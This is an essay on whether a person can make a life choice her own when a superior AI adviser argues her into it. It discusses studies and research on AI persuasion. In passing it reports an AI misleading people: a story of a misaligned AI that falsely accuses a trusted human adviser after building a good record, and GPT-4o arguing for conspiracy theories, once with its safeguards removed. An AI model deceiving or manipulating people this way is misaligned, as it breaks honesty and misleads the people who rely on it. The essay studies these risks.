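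The reply works well between a mother and a daughter, since Olivia can appreciate the reasons if Agnes takes the trouble. It works much less well when the person can't appreciate them. In the first version, Olivia can presumably see that animal suffering counts against eating meat, but not why it counts for enough to rule out every egg. Similarly, Ines in Case B notices the reasons for the wetland but can't weigh them. If the adviser knows this, it can't expect her to appreciate how strongly they support ten years of work. By Galley's definition, it is then not persuading her, and she is deferring bluntly to a conclusion that came with an argument. If the adviser overestimates her, she is still deferring, though the deference is inadvertent.

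Galley could relax his standard and say that noticing the reasons is enough for appreciating them. Then the adviser persuades Ines in Case B, but Agnes also persuades Olivia even when she doesn't care whether Olivia sees the point, and the distinction between blunt and subtle deference disappears. So Galley gives a good account of when persuaders are to blame, but he doesn't remove Price's worry about control. That worry would remain even if the adviser had no authoritative air, invited objections all evening and answered them charmingly.

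### What a teacher does differently

Teachers also know more than their students, and nobody thinks that an educated person's beliefs all belong to her teachers. Galley, citing the educator Paulo Freire, distinguishes teaching from persuasion by aim, since a teacher wants students to learn and is not trying to win them over to a particular view. That fits a philosophy seminar better than a chemistry lesson, because a chemistry teacher is not, and should not be, neutral about whether water contains oxygen.

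A better explanation is that a persuader succeeds once the other person agrees, while a teacher fails if students agree with everything but can't do the next problem. Exams include new problems to test for this. Students also have other teachers, who will notice if the first one taught them nonsense.

Ines's adviser could adopt the teacher's standard. Before she commits herself, it could give her survey data from several other drained sites, ask her to predict which of them would hold water, and have an independent ecologist mark her answers. She would need to know only enough for this decision, just as a student can check a proof without being her professor's equal. But there is no set material for teaching her to judge the claim that nothing else in her life outweighs the wetland, although practice in listing what she cares about would help.

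She might also trust the adviser first and learn afterwards. The blog post *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013) argues that accepting reliable testimony need not reduce anyone's understanding, and may even protect it by removing doubts that would have led them astray. Even if people shouldn't settle for being told, it doesn't follow that they shouldn't listen. Hills, however, suspects that forming one's own judgment usually requires treating the question as open again, which is difficult for someone who already has the answer. Her caution seems justified for long projects, since Ines will have dug a kilometre of ditches and sold the piano by the time she knows enough to reopen the question.

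### Growing into a project

Agnes Callard's book *Aspiration* (2018) describes how people come to value things they can't yet appreciate. For example, a student might enrol in a music appreciation class because she suspects that classical music has a value she mostly can't hear. She can't state her full reason for enrolling, since the class is meant to help her grasp it. Callard calls such reasons "proleptic". They draw partly on things the student already cares about, such as a good grade, and partly on a value she expects to see properly only later. An aspirant knows that her present grasp of the value is defective and works to improve it.

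This suggests a respectable way for Ines to adopt the wetland in Case B. She could say that she doesn't yet see why it is the right project but expects to, and that she will keep checking whether she does. But a good argument makes this attitude less likely, because if Ines finds every step convincing, she will think she already sees why and has nothing to aspire to. An adviser would help her by telling her how much of the argument she was taking on trust, even if that made her less enthusiastic.

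If she works at it, she will probably come to appreciate the wetland and learn things about it that no one could have told her at the start. But she may never be able to judge whether she was right to choose it over music, because she will not have spent the ten years on music. This matters a great deal in Case D, because if the adviser had defended composing, she would by now be hearing things in string quartets that she had previously missed, and would feel just as much at home. Growing into a project can therefore make it one's own, but it is poor evidence that one chose well.

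Ines can become fully competent to judge wetlands even if the gap between her and the adviser widens every year. The case is harder if the adviser's reasons are too complicated for any human to follow. Unlike Callard's student, Ines would then get no closer to understanding those reasons, and would always have to take the adviser's word for them. She could still choose this knowingly, as people do when they enter a monastery and vow obedience. The decision to trust would then be hers, and so would whatever she came to love about the wetland, but she could not truthfully say that she saw why the adviser was right.

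### Advisers that recommend and advisers that ask

Philosophers who propose AI moral advisers disagree about whether these should give answers. Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu, in *The Artificial Moral Advisor* (2018), propose one that does. The user tells the system her moral values, and it gathers the relevant facts and works out which option fits those values best. They model it on the "ideal observer" of moral theory, an imaginary judge who is fully informed and consistent. They think it would respect the user's autonomy, because the standards are her own and she is free to ignore the advice.

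In *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (2020), Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers object that such a system leaves its users too passive. They would receive better answers without becoming better at moral thinking. Lara and Deckers want an assistant that questions people instead. It would supply facts, ask users what they mean by their terms, point out conclusions that don't follow and remind them of their biases, but users would reach their own conclusions.

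The recommending system puts Ines in Case C, except that she supplies the values. This is better than an adviser that tells her what she most wants. It is also candid, since she knows she is taking the system's word and can ask how often it has been right. But she has to state her values beforehand, and people often discover what they care about only while deciding. If she forgets to mention that she can't bear working alone outdoors, the system will still recommend the wetland.

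The questioning system behaves more like a teacher, and it might well give Ines the abilities she lacks in Case B. But questions can also steer her toward a particular answer. In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates leads an uneducated slave boy to work out how to double the area of a square, mostly by asking questions. The boy first doubles the side, then sees from the drawing that this makes the square four times as large. He can catch his own mistakes because he can count the squares. Even so, Socrates says the boy's new opinions are like a dream, and that he will have knowledge only after answering the same questions many times and in various ways.

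Ines cannot check her conclusion by counting squares. Her adviser might ask whether anyone will be playing her music in fifty years, or which pieces she would regret never having written. Both questions are fair, and which one it asks could decide how she spends the next ten years. Because she supplied every answer herself, she would also be readier to think of the conclusion as her own. A Socratic adviser can therefore produce Case D, just as one that argues can. Lara and Deckers can fairly reply that they care about the user's skill, not her conclusion. But then their assistant should be judged by whether Ines reasons better afterwards when she talks to somebody else.

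Later work has focused more on motivation. Ethan Landes, Cristina Voinea and Radu Uszkai argue in *Rage against the Authority Machines* that artificial moral advisers improve people by inspiring them to act well, not by merely telling them what to do. An inspiring adviser would address Howell's concern about beliefs with no feelings attached. But it would not improve Ines's ability to tell a sound argument from an unsound one, and might make her less inclined to try. The human-agency standard in OpenAI's 2026 Model Spec is closer to the questioning design because it mentions understanding.

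The adviser can handle each of Ines's premises differently. On soil and water, it may as well make a recommendation and show her its record, because she can rely on the facts and still judge for herself what they mean for her. It should ask her what she wants from the ten years. Whether anything else outweighs the wetland is harder to handle, because the adviser may see something she has missed, but its list would crowd out hers. It could let her write her own list first, then show her what it would add.

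## Arguments a person can follow but cannot check

With short arguments on familiar subjects, people follow the steps and evaluate them at the same time, and hardly notice the difference. In Case B, Ines can follow the steps but cannot properly evaluate them.

One reason is that she cannot test some of the premises. For example, the claim that the wetland would matter to people more reliably than her music compares two ways she could spend a decade, and she will live only one of them.

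An error may also be too subtle for Ines to see. She agreed that she wants to make something that goes on "mattering to other people" because she was picturing people who love a piece of music. Suppose the adviser's evidence for the wetland is that it would keep floodwater out of two hundred kitchens downstream. The wetland would be useful to the owners of those kitchens, but most of them would never think about it. The meaning of "mattering" has changed from being loved to being useful. The change is obvious once someone points it out, but Ines read the argument twice and missed it both times.

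Counterarguments may also be missing. No further fact can undo a valid geometry proof with true premises, but one more fact about Ines's knees or the neighbouring farmer's drainage rights could reverse the conclusion of a practical argument without changing any of its steps.

### Forty steps that each look right

Each of the four premises in the adviser's argument summarizes several smaller steps. If there are ten steps under each premise, and each step is independently 98% likely to be sound, the probability that all forty are sound is 0.98^40, or about 45%. Ines could therefore be reasonable in accepting each step and still be more likely than not to have accepted an argument with at least one unsound step.

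For the whole argument to have a 95% chance of being sound, each step would need about a 99.87% chance. Ines would have to distinguish steps that fail one time in 50 from steps that fail about one time in 780, and nobody can do that just by reading carefully. A long argument may even feel stronger to her than a short one, because she has forty chances to agree with it.

The figure of 0.45 depends on the steps failing independently. Steps that rest on the same survey data tend to fail together, which raises the probability that the whole argument is sound. That probability could be as high as 98% if all the failures coincided, or as low as 20% if no two ever did. A broken argument can also have a true conclusion. If the wetland would still be the better choice in half the cases where the argument is broken, the probability that it is the better choice is about 72%.

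Ines can't have software check every step of the argument, as mathematicians can with a long proof, because the steps include a forecast about soil and a comparison between birdsong and string quartets.

### Six true considerations out of twenty

An adviser can also mislead without a single bad step. Suppose twenty equally strong considerations bear on Ines's choice, ten for the wetland and ten for composing. The adviser tells her only six, all true and all for the wetland. Ines starts at even odds, and each one doubles her odds in favour of the wetland, so she ends at 64 to 1, or more than 98% confidence. The full list would have left her at even odds, because the ten considerations for composing would have cancelled the ten for the wetland.

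Her arithmetic would be fine if those six considerations were the only ones. She mistakenly treats the adviser's silence about the other fourteen as a sign that they don't exist. If she knew that the adviser would produce six points for the wetland whatever was on the full list, hearing them should not change her opinion. She would learn more if it tried to find six and could find only two.

A few concessions don't help much. If the adviser adds two of the points for composing, Ines still reaches 16 to 1 and probably thinks the adviser has been fair. The adviser could also use the same list to take her to 64 to 1 in favour of composing, which puts her in Case D. Deliberate omission raises its own questions about manipulation, but an adviser could produce the same imbalance by accident if it mentions whatever it finds most striking.

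Marin (2024), in *Toxic Online Environments are what Makes Rational Persuasion Become Wrongful*, describes someone who looks online for advice on eating more healthily and finds two camps, one recommending a lot of fat and the other a lot of carbohydrate. One says that LDL cholesterol is the blood marker to watch, and the other prefers the ratio of triglycerides to HDL. Both can cite scientific studies. Something minor, such as which side speaks first, decides the matter, because a person with no medical training can't decide it by the strength of the reasons. Marin points out that this still counts as rational persuasion on Mitchell and Douglas's definition, although the choice of diet could be disastrous for the person's health.

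The order wouldn't matter to an ideal reasoner who heard every argument, because the doublings and halvings come to the same total whichever side goes first. Going first helps because people often stop listening once they are convinced.

### Clarity as a reason to stop

In *The seductions of clarity*, Nguyen explains how someone can stop thinking about a question too early without being lazy or foolish. People don't have time to investigate every question fully, and practical questions have no natural end, because a surprising fact can always overturn the answer. So people need a rough signal that they have thought enough, and Nguyen suggests that the feeling of clarity is one. People keep investigating while they feel confused and move on once things seem clear.

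The feeling of clarity usually accompanies understanding, but it can occur without it. An inaccurate system of ideas can still make it easy to sort cases, see connections and explain new events. Nguyen's main examples are conspiracy theories, in which every event immediately has an explanation, and the scores that bureaucracies use, such as the Human Development Index, which sums up a country's quality of life in one number. Designing a system to feel clear is easier for someone who doesn't also have to make it fit the facts.

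Ines's adviser could have this effect by telling her that the wetland would attract four thousand visitors a year, while her quartets might find three hundred listeners. She could quickly compare the numbers and never ask what a visit or an evening of music is worth. She could also easily explain the argument to her friends, and being easy to explain is one thing that makes a subject feel clear.

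Nguyen adds that an environment can be hostile to clear thinking without anyone intending harm, as an excellent pastry shop is hostile to someone on a diet. An honest adviser that explains everything well may create such an environment. The better its explanations become, the sooner Ines will feel that she has thought enough, even when the adviser is wrong. She may also be unable to set that feeling aside. Nie (2024) argues in *The dark side of clarity* that the experience of clarity can in some cases causally compel belief.

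The philosopher J. D. Trout, whom Nguyen discusses, thinks that scientists should largely ignore the feeling of understanding and judge explanations by whether they make good predictions. Nguyen replies that this suits scientific communities better than people trying to get through an ordinary day. But Ines is planning ten years ahead and has time to test some predictions. She could ask the adviser what the water level should be in each of the next two Februaries, write down the answers, and compare them with the actual levels. That would test the hydrology, but not the claim that nothing else in her life matters more.

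### Being convinced as evidence

Ines might reason that an argument this convincing probably has some merit. Whether she is right depends on how often the adviser would convince her of something false. Suppose it argues for 100 true claims and 100 false ones, and convinces her of 95 of the true ones and 90 of the false ones.

| | Ines is convinced | Ines is not convinced |
|---|---|---|
| 100 true claims | 95 | 5 |
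| 100 false claims | 90 | 10 |
| Share of these claims that are true | 51% | 33% |

Before hearing the argument, Ines should think a claim from this collection is 50% likely to be true. Being convinced should raise that only to about 51%. Failing to be convinced would be much more informative, because it should lower the figure to 33%. Suppose a less skilful friend convinces her of 60 of the true claims and 20 of the false ones. She would accept fewer true claims, but being convinced would be stronger evidence that a claim was true, since 75% of the claims she accepted would be true.

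These rates are an undercutting defeater, which is information that removes the support a piece of evidence gave without being evidence for the opposite. If a wall looks red and someone then learns that a red lamp is shining on it, the wall's look is no longer evidence that it is red, though it may still be red. Similarly, the table removes nearly all the support that Ines's being convinced seemed to provide, but it isn't evidence that the wetland is a bad idea, so she should return to roughly the opinion she held before the conversation. An ecologist's report that the site can't hold water, by contrast, would be evidence against the project.

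Deller (2026), in *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI*, argues that AI could create this problem for beliefs formed through argument in general. McKenna's reply, *Persuasive Capacity, Not Persuasive Power* (2026), sets out the reasoning. The people who train AI systems can tell when an answer persuades them, but increasingly they won't know enough to tell whether it is true. So, even without malign intentions, they will probably be better at making the systems persuasive than at making them truthful. The systems will then produce persuasive arguments for any conclusion, including many arguments that Deller calls infelicitous, meaning that the conclusion is false or the argument doesn't give good reasons for it. Once there are enough of these, an argument's persuasiveness no longer indicates that it is good. Beliefs based on such arguments are not knowledge, even when they happen to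 be true.

Deller compares this to testing diamonds. Jewellers used to identify real diamonds by how well they conduct heat. The test worked until the 1990s, when manufacturers began to mass-produce moissanite, which also passes it. The test became useless because such fakes were common, not merely because they were possible. Deller's argument likewise depends on a claim about how many bad arguments are actually in circulation, unlike Descartes's worry that a person might always be deceived.

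The difference matters for Case B. A subtly broken argument would have convinced Ines just as well, but that possibility alone may not defeat her belief. *Defeater Goes External* holds that a defeater must meet the same standards as the warrant it removes, and that the mere suspicion of a problem isn't enough. Ines would need some evidence about how often her adviser produces convincing arguments for false conclusions. In Case D, the adviser could have convinced her of the opposite, and if she learns this, she has some of that evidence. If she doesn't learn it, she is blameless in relying on her conviction, but it is still a poor guide to whether she should restore the wetland.

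McKenna agrees that there is a problem but thinks Deller has misidentified its source. For McKenna, the problem is the number of arguments. AI systems can produce so many, on every side of every question and at almost no cost, that nobody could properly examine more than a few. This would be a problem even if the arguments were no more persuasive than good human ones. The diamond example supports McKenna on this point, since moissanite only had to pass the test, and passing it by a wider margin would have made no difference.

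For Ines, who is talking privately to one adviser, the number of arguments in the world may matter less than which claims her own adviser chooses to defend. If it defended 95 true claims for every five false ones and was just as persuasive as in the table, she would end up with about 90 true beliefs and four or five false ones. So an adviser's persuasive power is not enough to undermine her confidence. It does so only when there is also reason to doubt that the adviser mostly defends what is true. (The rates in the table are invented, but *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports experiments with AI arguing on both sides.)

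### Refusing to be moved

The blogger Scott Alexander thinks people should often refuse to be moved by arguments they can't assess. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013) he recalls reading Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around imaginary catastrophes involving the planets. Velikovsky's account seemed obviously correct to him until he read the rebuttals, which seemed so devastating that he couldn't believe he had been taken in. Replies to the rebuttals then convinced him that he had been silly to doubt Velikovsky, and he went back and forth for several more rounds.

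Alexander got out of this by reading other cranks. Several were nearly as gifted as Velikovsky, and each seemed to have proved a theory incompatible with the others. At most one could be right, so he concluded that he was gullible about ancient history and decided to believe the archaeology professors. If someone now gives him a brilliant argument about the Early Bronze Age, he will agree that it makes complete sense but won't change his mind.

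Alexander was in effect estimating a number in the second row of the table when he read the other cranks. Someone who finds five incompatible theories convincing has been convinced by at least four false ones. Alexander says that if false arguments sound just as convincing as true ones, convincingness is no evidence either way, and one should stick with one's prior opinion. The arithmetic supports this, but he goes too far when he adds that he won't admit even the slightest possibility that the other person is right. If Ines gave the wetland a one in five chance of being the better choice before the conversation, sticking with her prior means still giving it one in five.

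Alexander trusts his own reason on most subjects and applies this policy only to notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about. He thinks responsible doctors do something similar when they ignore exciting new studies, many of which are wrong, until reviewers have compared and filtered them. Ines has no reviewers to wait for, because the adviser made its argument for her alone.

If she refuses to be convinced by arguments she can't check, she loses the sound ones too. How much she loses depends on the adviser. If it defends true and false claims equally often, as in the table, she misses 95 true beliefs and avoids 90 false ones, so the loss and the gain are nearly equal. If it defends 95 true claims for every five false ones, she gives up about 90 true beliefs to avoid four or five errors. She is equally unable to assess the arguments in both cases, so that inability alone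 can't be a good enough reason to refuse.

According to McKenna, Deller raises this drawback in reply to people who hope that natural caution will protect us from persuasive AI. Either our caution lets the arguments through, or it is so extreme that it also keeps out good arguments, which is another way of losing the ability to learn from argument. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of research on persuasion and deception by language models, also considers the possibility that people will become stubbornly resistant even to appealing arguments.

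Refusal also preserves the mistakes a person started with. If Ines wildly overestimates her musical talent and ignores every argument she can't check, she will stay at the piano for ten years. Alexander thinks people who never learn to be helpless are more likely to become terrorists or homeopaths, but he is glad they exist because only they can discover that something everyone takes for granted is wrong.

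### When to believe the experts instead

Alexander's decision to believe the professors resembles a more general policy that Michael Huemer had already defended in *Is Critical Thinking Epistemically Responsible?* (2005). Huemer considers an ordinary person who wants a true belief about a public controversy. She can adopt the view of most experts, suspend judgment, or assess the arguments herself. Huemer thinks the last option, which teachers usually recommend, is never the best in the cases he describes. If the experts agree, she should believe them, because they are at least as intelligent as she is and have studied the subject for longer. If they disagree, she should suspend judgment, because the question is probably too hard for her too.

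He compares this to choosing between two measuring devices, one right 80% of the time and the other 60%. Anyone who could use only one would choose the first, even if the second were their own eyes.

One could use both devices. Huemer replies that an ordinary person's impression would deserve very little weight beside the opinions of all the experts, and that people tend to give their own impressions too much weight. But the worse device can still be useful. If the two make their mistakes independently, and true and false answers are equally likely initially, the better device is right 86% of the time when they agree and only 73% of the time when they disagree. Disagreement is never a reason to adopt the worse device's answer, but it is a reason to be less confident and perhaps ask somebody else.

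Ines's agreement in Case B isn't independent evidence for the adviser's conclusion, because the adviser's argument produced it. Once the argument has convinced her, she will accept the conclusion whether or not it is right. If she wants her opinion to provide extra evidence, she has to form it before she hears the argument.

Huemer also describes a student who, after completing a course in critical thinking and studying moral philosophy carefully, reports that non-cognitivism (roughly, the view that moral judgments don't state facts) is correct. Hardly any professor would adopt the view on the student's word. Yet if the student's careful thinking isn't a good enough reason for the professor, it is hard to see why it should be good enough for the student. Similarly, if a friend told Ines that an AI had argued him into restoring a wetland and that he couldn't find a flaw in the argument, she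 would probably not conclude that he had found the best use of his next ten years. Her own failure to find a flaw deserves about as much weight as his, unless she knows something about herself that matters to the argument.

Grundmann, in *Facing Epistemic Authorities*, likewise thinks that the ideal of using one's own critical thinking without restriction is flawed and helps to explain conspiracy thinking and distrust of experts. This view is in tension with Kant's advice that people should use their own understanding. However, the argument, as Huemer's critic Vaidya reconstructs it, assumes that thinking for oneself is responsible only if it is the most reliable strategy available. That premise fits someone who wants to know whether it will rain, but it is less convincing for someone who is deciding how to live and wants to see why the decision is right.

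Huemer exempts personal decisions because experts don't publish opinions about them. A superior adviser partly removes the reason for this exemption, since it could be an expert on Ines's next ten years. But Huemer wants people to consult several experts, and a thousand copies of the same system would hardly count as a consensus.

He also allows people to think for themselves when the experts are more biased than ordinary people. He cites Hilary Kornblith's point that intelligence can make bias worse by helping people find justifications for what they already want to believe. So the adviser's brilliance isn't much comfort to Ines if the adviser is biased.

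### A sincere adviser with a mistaken philosophy

An adviser can be sincere, careful and unbiased by any interest of its own, and still be wrong. Imagine that Ines's adviser believes a life goes better the longer its effects last, and prefers the wetland for this reason. It tells her so, and it would change its mind if someone showed it that the view was mistaken. The view is mistaken, but nobody has found the error.

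If the adviser were wrong about the water, the field would dry out and Ines would notice, but no comparable event would reveal its mistake about what makes a life go well. The wetland fills with birds, people enjoy it for decades, and everyone who shares the adviser's philosophy counts this as a success. Looking for a lie or a hidden motive won't help either, because there isn't one.

Deller's point about training is especially serious here. If developers try to make a system better at ethics by asking philosophers to grade its arguments, the system will learn to produce arguments that philosophers find convincing. Engineers who grade bridge designs learn to grade better when some of the bridges fail, but philosophers have little to correct them except other arguments, which they judge by the same sense of what is convincing. A second system that learned from the same graders might well endorse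 the first system's mistakes, so consulting it would not help much.

Ethics does have some checks. Philosophers can show that a view contradicts itself, relies on a false claim about the world, or has consequences that hardly anyone can accept. But the last kind of objection is seldom decisive, because a clever adviser can reply that people's reactions are unreliable in this case and explain how they came to have them. The adviser is sometimes right, since people have had to give up deeply held moral convictions before, but Ines has no good way of telling when.

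McKenna asks whether Deller's argument would also count against human intellectuals. Intellectuals defend incompatible conclusions, so a fairly large share of their arguments must be bad, and many of the bad ones persuade somebody. Yet it would be surprising if nobody could learn anything from intellectuals. McKenna thinks Deller's best reply is that humans produce persuasive arguments slowly and with effort, so the bad ones remain comparatively scarce.

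In philosophy, though, it may be better to accept part of the unwelcome conclusion. Someone convinced by one brilliant book about free will has little evidence that it is right, because an equally brilliant book on the other side would probably have convinced him too. Many people already act as if they believed this. Alexander says he has never heard a coherent rebuttal of Nick Bostrom's argument that we may be living in a computer simulation, but he has also never met anyone who fully accepts it and lives accordingly.

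Huemer advises suspending judgment where experts disagree. Ines can do this about the adviser's philosophy, but she still has to decide how to spend the next ten years. She could ask how the choice would look if it didn't matter how long the effects of a life last. If the wetland is still the better choice on several competing views of a good life, a mistake in one of them matters less. If the whole case depends on one contested view, she should know that before she sells the piano. The adviser would still work out the comparison for her, but she can read what human defenders of the competing views say.

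### What a track record restores

Even when Ines can't check an argument, she may be able to check the adviser's record. Dutilh Novaes (2023) suggests that whether an argument changes anyone's mind may depend more on its source than on its content, because people have to choose whom to listen to before they can consider what is said.

If the adviser has been right in 95 of 100 comparable recommendations, Ines has good reason to be about 95% confident in the wetland before she hears the argument for it. If the adviser would convince her of 95% of true claims and 90% of false ones, being convinced raises her confidence only slightly. So the track record restores her warrant, but nearly all of that warrant comes from knowing that the adviser recommended the wetland. She would have had almost as much in Case C, without hearing any of the argument.

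*Bootstrapping and Persuasive Argumentation* uses the term "persuasion via trust" for cases where a person believes a claim because someone else asserted it. Ines has been through a long argument and would probably not describe herself this way, but her grounds for belief are mostly of this kind. For the premises she can't check, the record gives her only a good reason to defer.

The first premise is an exception, because it is about what she wants. Suppose she would accept a true claim about her own wishes 95% of the time and a false one only 20% of the time. If she began at even odds, accepting such a claim should raise her confidence to about 83%, so her own judgment gives her some evidence here. Her warrant for the whole plan is therefore mixed, because she relies on the adviser for the claims about water but partly on herself for the purpose it should serve.

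A single percentage can also hide the limits of a track record. An adviser that is right 95 times out of 100 could have made all five of its mistakes on the only five questions about how to live. It would then have an excellent record on soil chemistry but have been wrong every time on the kind of question Ines is about to ask. For the mistaken philosopher, there may be no record at all.

An adviser's success on other matters can make an error harder to catch. In a story from the LessWrong post *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive*, a politician dismisses an AI's concerns about an infrastructure bill, and the state ends up spending $40 million on emergency repairs. The politician learns to listen. Later the AI falsely claims that a longtime human adviser is disloyal, and the claim looks no different from its earlier surprising claims that turned out to be true. One commenter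 objects that persuasion is the wrong name for this, and that the real problem is the temptation to defer to a very competent AI on every question. The objection seems right, and it also applies to Ines, because weaker arguments are enough to persuade her as her adviser's record grows.

To do more than defer, Ines has to become harder to convince of false things. She could ask an ecologist to write twenty short arguments about drained land, plant a flaw in ten of them, and see which ones she accepts. If, after a year of study, she accepted 95% of the sound arguments and only 30% of the flawed ones, finding an argument convincing would again be evidence that it was sound. It would raise the probability from 50% to about 76%, whatever the adviser's record was. But the ecologist can plant only flaws that an ecologist would think of, so even with a perfect score she would learn little about her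 ability to catch flaws that only a superior adviser could make.

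## What experiments show about how people respond to AI arguments

Experiments can partly answer how often a skilled adviser would convince someone like Ines of something false, and researchers have begun to run them with chatbots. Participants discuss government policy, conspiracy theories and physics puzzles, which are easier to study than how best to spend ten years.

### AI against debaters and canvassers

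In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared chatbots with people who persuade competitively or professionally. Their four experiments, run between October 2025 and May 2026, covered 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a stance on UK policy from 0 to 100, chatted for about 14 minutes with a partner who argued for the stance, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers did not tell them whether the partner was human.

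The chatbots included versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini, and were instructed to persuade by providing information. The human persuaders included the best performers from an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how much each group changed people's views, compared with a control group who chatted about a non-political topic.

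| Persuader | Average shift, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Tournament's best performers | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 to 14 |

None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments had an estimated persuasive effect above the AI average. Among people who initially opposed a stance, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the various human groups.

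The AI's main advantage was probably speed. It answered in under a second with 294 words on average, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' pace and length, its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters. Across 13 groups of persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive the groups were, while the number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%. This evidence is only suggestive, because it compares group averages and the researchers never varied the number of claims alone. LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* describes an earlier study with almost 77,000 people and 19 models, which also found that arguments packed with facts persuaded best and tended to become less accurate as they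 became denser.

Hackenburg and colleagues offer three explanations of why more claims persuade more, but their data do not distinguish between them. Each claim might add a little persuasive force. More claims might make it more likely that one of them concerns something the listener cares about. Or listeners might treat the number of claims as a sign of a strong case. On the first two explanations, people are responding to particular reasons, but on the third they are responding more to the number of claims than to their content.

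Whichever explanation is right, participants were bad at telling accurate claims from inaccurate ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were also as strongly associated as accurate ones with participants' feeling that they had learned a lot. Ines in Case B is in much the same position, except that her adviser is honest.

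The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking either to Claude Opus 4.6 or to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for that charity for years. The AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7.

The effects faded, however. In September 2026, 2,782 people from the first three experiments rated the policies again, most of them about ten months after the conversation. In this group, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. If Ines's enthusiasm for the wetland behaved like an opinion about UK policy, most of it would be gone before her first full year was over, and she would need some other reason to keep digging.

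### Whether the truth has an advantage

An encouraging early result came from *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), in which GPT-4 Turbo discussed the evidence with 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory. Their belief fell by about 20%, and the drop was still there two months later. But the AI argued only for the truth, so the experiment couldn't show whether that made it more persuasive.

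*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* tested whether GPT-4o could raise belief in conspiracy theories as well as lower it. The 2,724 American participants each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and GPT-4o was randomly assigned to argue for or against it. The first of three experiments, with 1,092 people, used a version of the model with its safeguards removed. It raised belief by 13.7 points out of 100 when it argued for the theory and lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against it, and the difference in size between the two effects was not statistically significant. The second experiment, with 814 people, used the ordinary GPT-4o and found similar effects, a rise of 11.9 points and a fall of 12.9.

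Participants also rated the arguments for the conspiracy as stronger than the debunking arguments (4.11 against 3.84 on a five-point scale). Their trust in AI rose more after it had misled them than after it had corrected them. They had chosen theories they half believed, so they may have welcomed agreement more than correction. However, debunking shifted 16% of people by 40 points or more, twice the share for arguments supporting the conspiracy.

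These experiments come close to Case D, since a coin toss decided which way people's beliefs moved. They don't show that any one person would have moved equally far in either direction, because each person first heard only one side. Some did move both ways within a session, though. After the misleading conversation, the researchers told them about the deception and had another instance of the AI rebut the false claims. In the first experiment, belief then fell 17.7 points, to below where it had started.

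This helps with errors that somebody has already found, but nobody can tell Ines which of her adviser's claims are false. The third experiment, with 818 people, tested prevention instead. Instructing GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments greatly reduced its power to promote conspiracy theories, probably because little true evidence supports them. The instruction would do much less against an adviser that has six true points for the wetland and tends to leave out the points for composing.

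*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, each with between 123 and 420 participants, that used questions with known answers. For example, if a sourdough starter doubles in size every day, on which day is it half as big as on day ten? The answer is day nine, but people are tempted to say day five. Participants answered 30 such questions and then discussed five of them with an assistant that argued for an assigned answer. The assistant was GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments, and either GPT-5 or another participant in the fourth.

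To isolate the effect of truth, the researchers pooled 677 conversations in which the AI disagreed with the participant and its track record didn't indicate whether it was right this time. The AI persuaded participants 81% of the time when its answer was true and 71% when it was false. If Ines's adviser defended true and false claims equally often and convinced her at these rates, being convinced should raise her confidence in a claim from 50% to only about 53%, and not being convinced should lower it to about 40%. So the undercutting defeater that threatens her in Case B has some empirical support, at least for an adviser that argues whichever side it is given.

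Even this small advantage depended on how confident people were beforehand. The researchers estimate it at about one percentage point for people who were 50% confident in their own answer and about 17 points for people who were 90% confident. Nearly all of the difference came from people who were confident in a correct answer and kept it. But confidence was not much of a guide to who was right, since 45% of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

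The fourth experiment compared AI with human persuaders. People arguing for an assigned answer succeeded 65% of the time when it was true and 33% when it was false, while GPT-5 succeeded 78% and 63% of the time. By these figures, being persuaded by a random stranger would justify about 66% confidence that the answer is true, and being persuaded by GPT-5 about 55%. This gap could be due to chance. It may also reflect honesty more than skill, because the human persuaders did worst when they had to defend a false answer after giving the true one themselves.

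### Learning that an adviser is unreliable

Ines could protect herself by noticing that an adviser is often wrong. Jones and colleagues tested this with an assistant that was right on all of the first four questions for some participants and wrong on all four for others. Only some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation. The table shows how often the assistant won the fifth round.

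| Participants | Right four times before | Wrong four times before |
|---|---|---|
| Unsure of their answer, with feedback | 95% | 61% |
| Unsure of their answer, no feedback | 90% | 89% |
| Confident and correct, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Confident and correct, no feedback | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, an assistant that was always wrong was about as persuasive as one that was always right (the difference between 38% and 48% could be chance). Even with feedback, people who were unsure followed the unreliable assistant more than half the time. Trust mostly started high and fell when people saw mistakes.

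In the second experiment, participants without feedback estimated that the reliable assistant had said fewer incorrect things than the unreliable one, but they followed both equally often. They may have been sure enough to keep their own answer to a question, but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable. Participants who got feedback could tell that the assistant was often wrong, but not whether it was making mistakes or following instructions to mislead.

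This makes a track record less useful to Ines than it looks, because she can learn from it only if she finds out how the earlier advice turned out. She would find that out for water forecasts, but hardly ever for advice about how to live.

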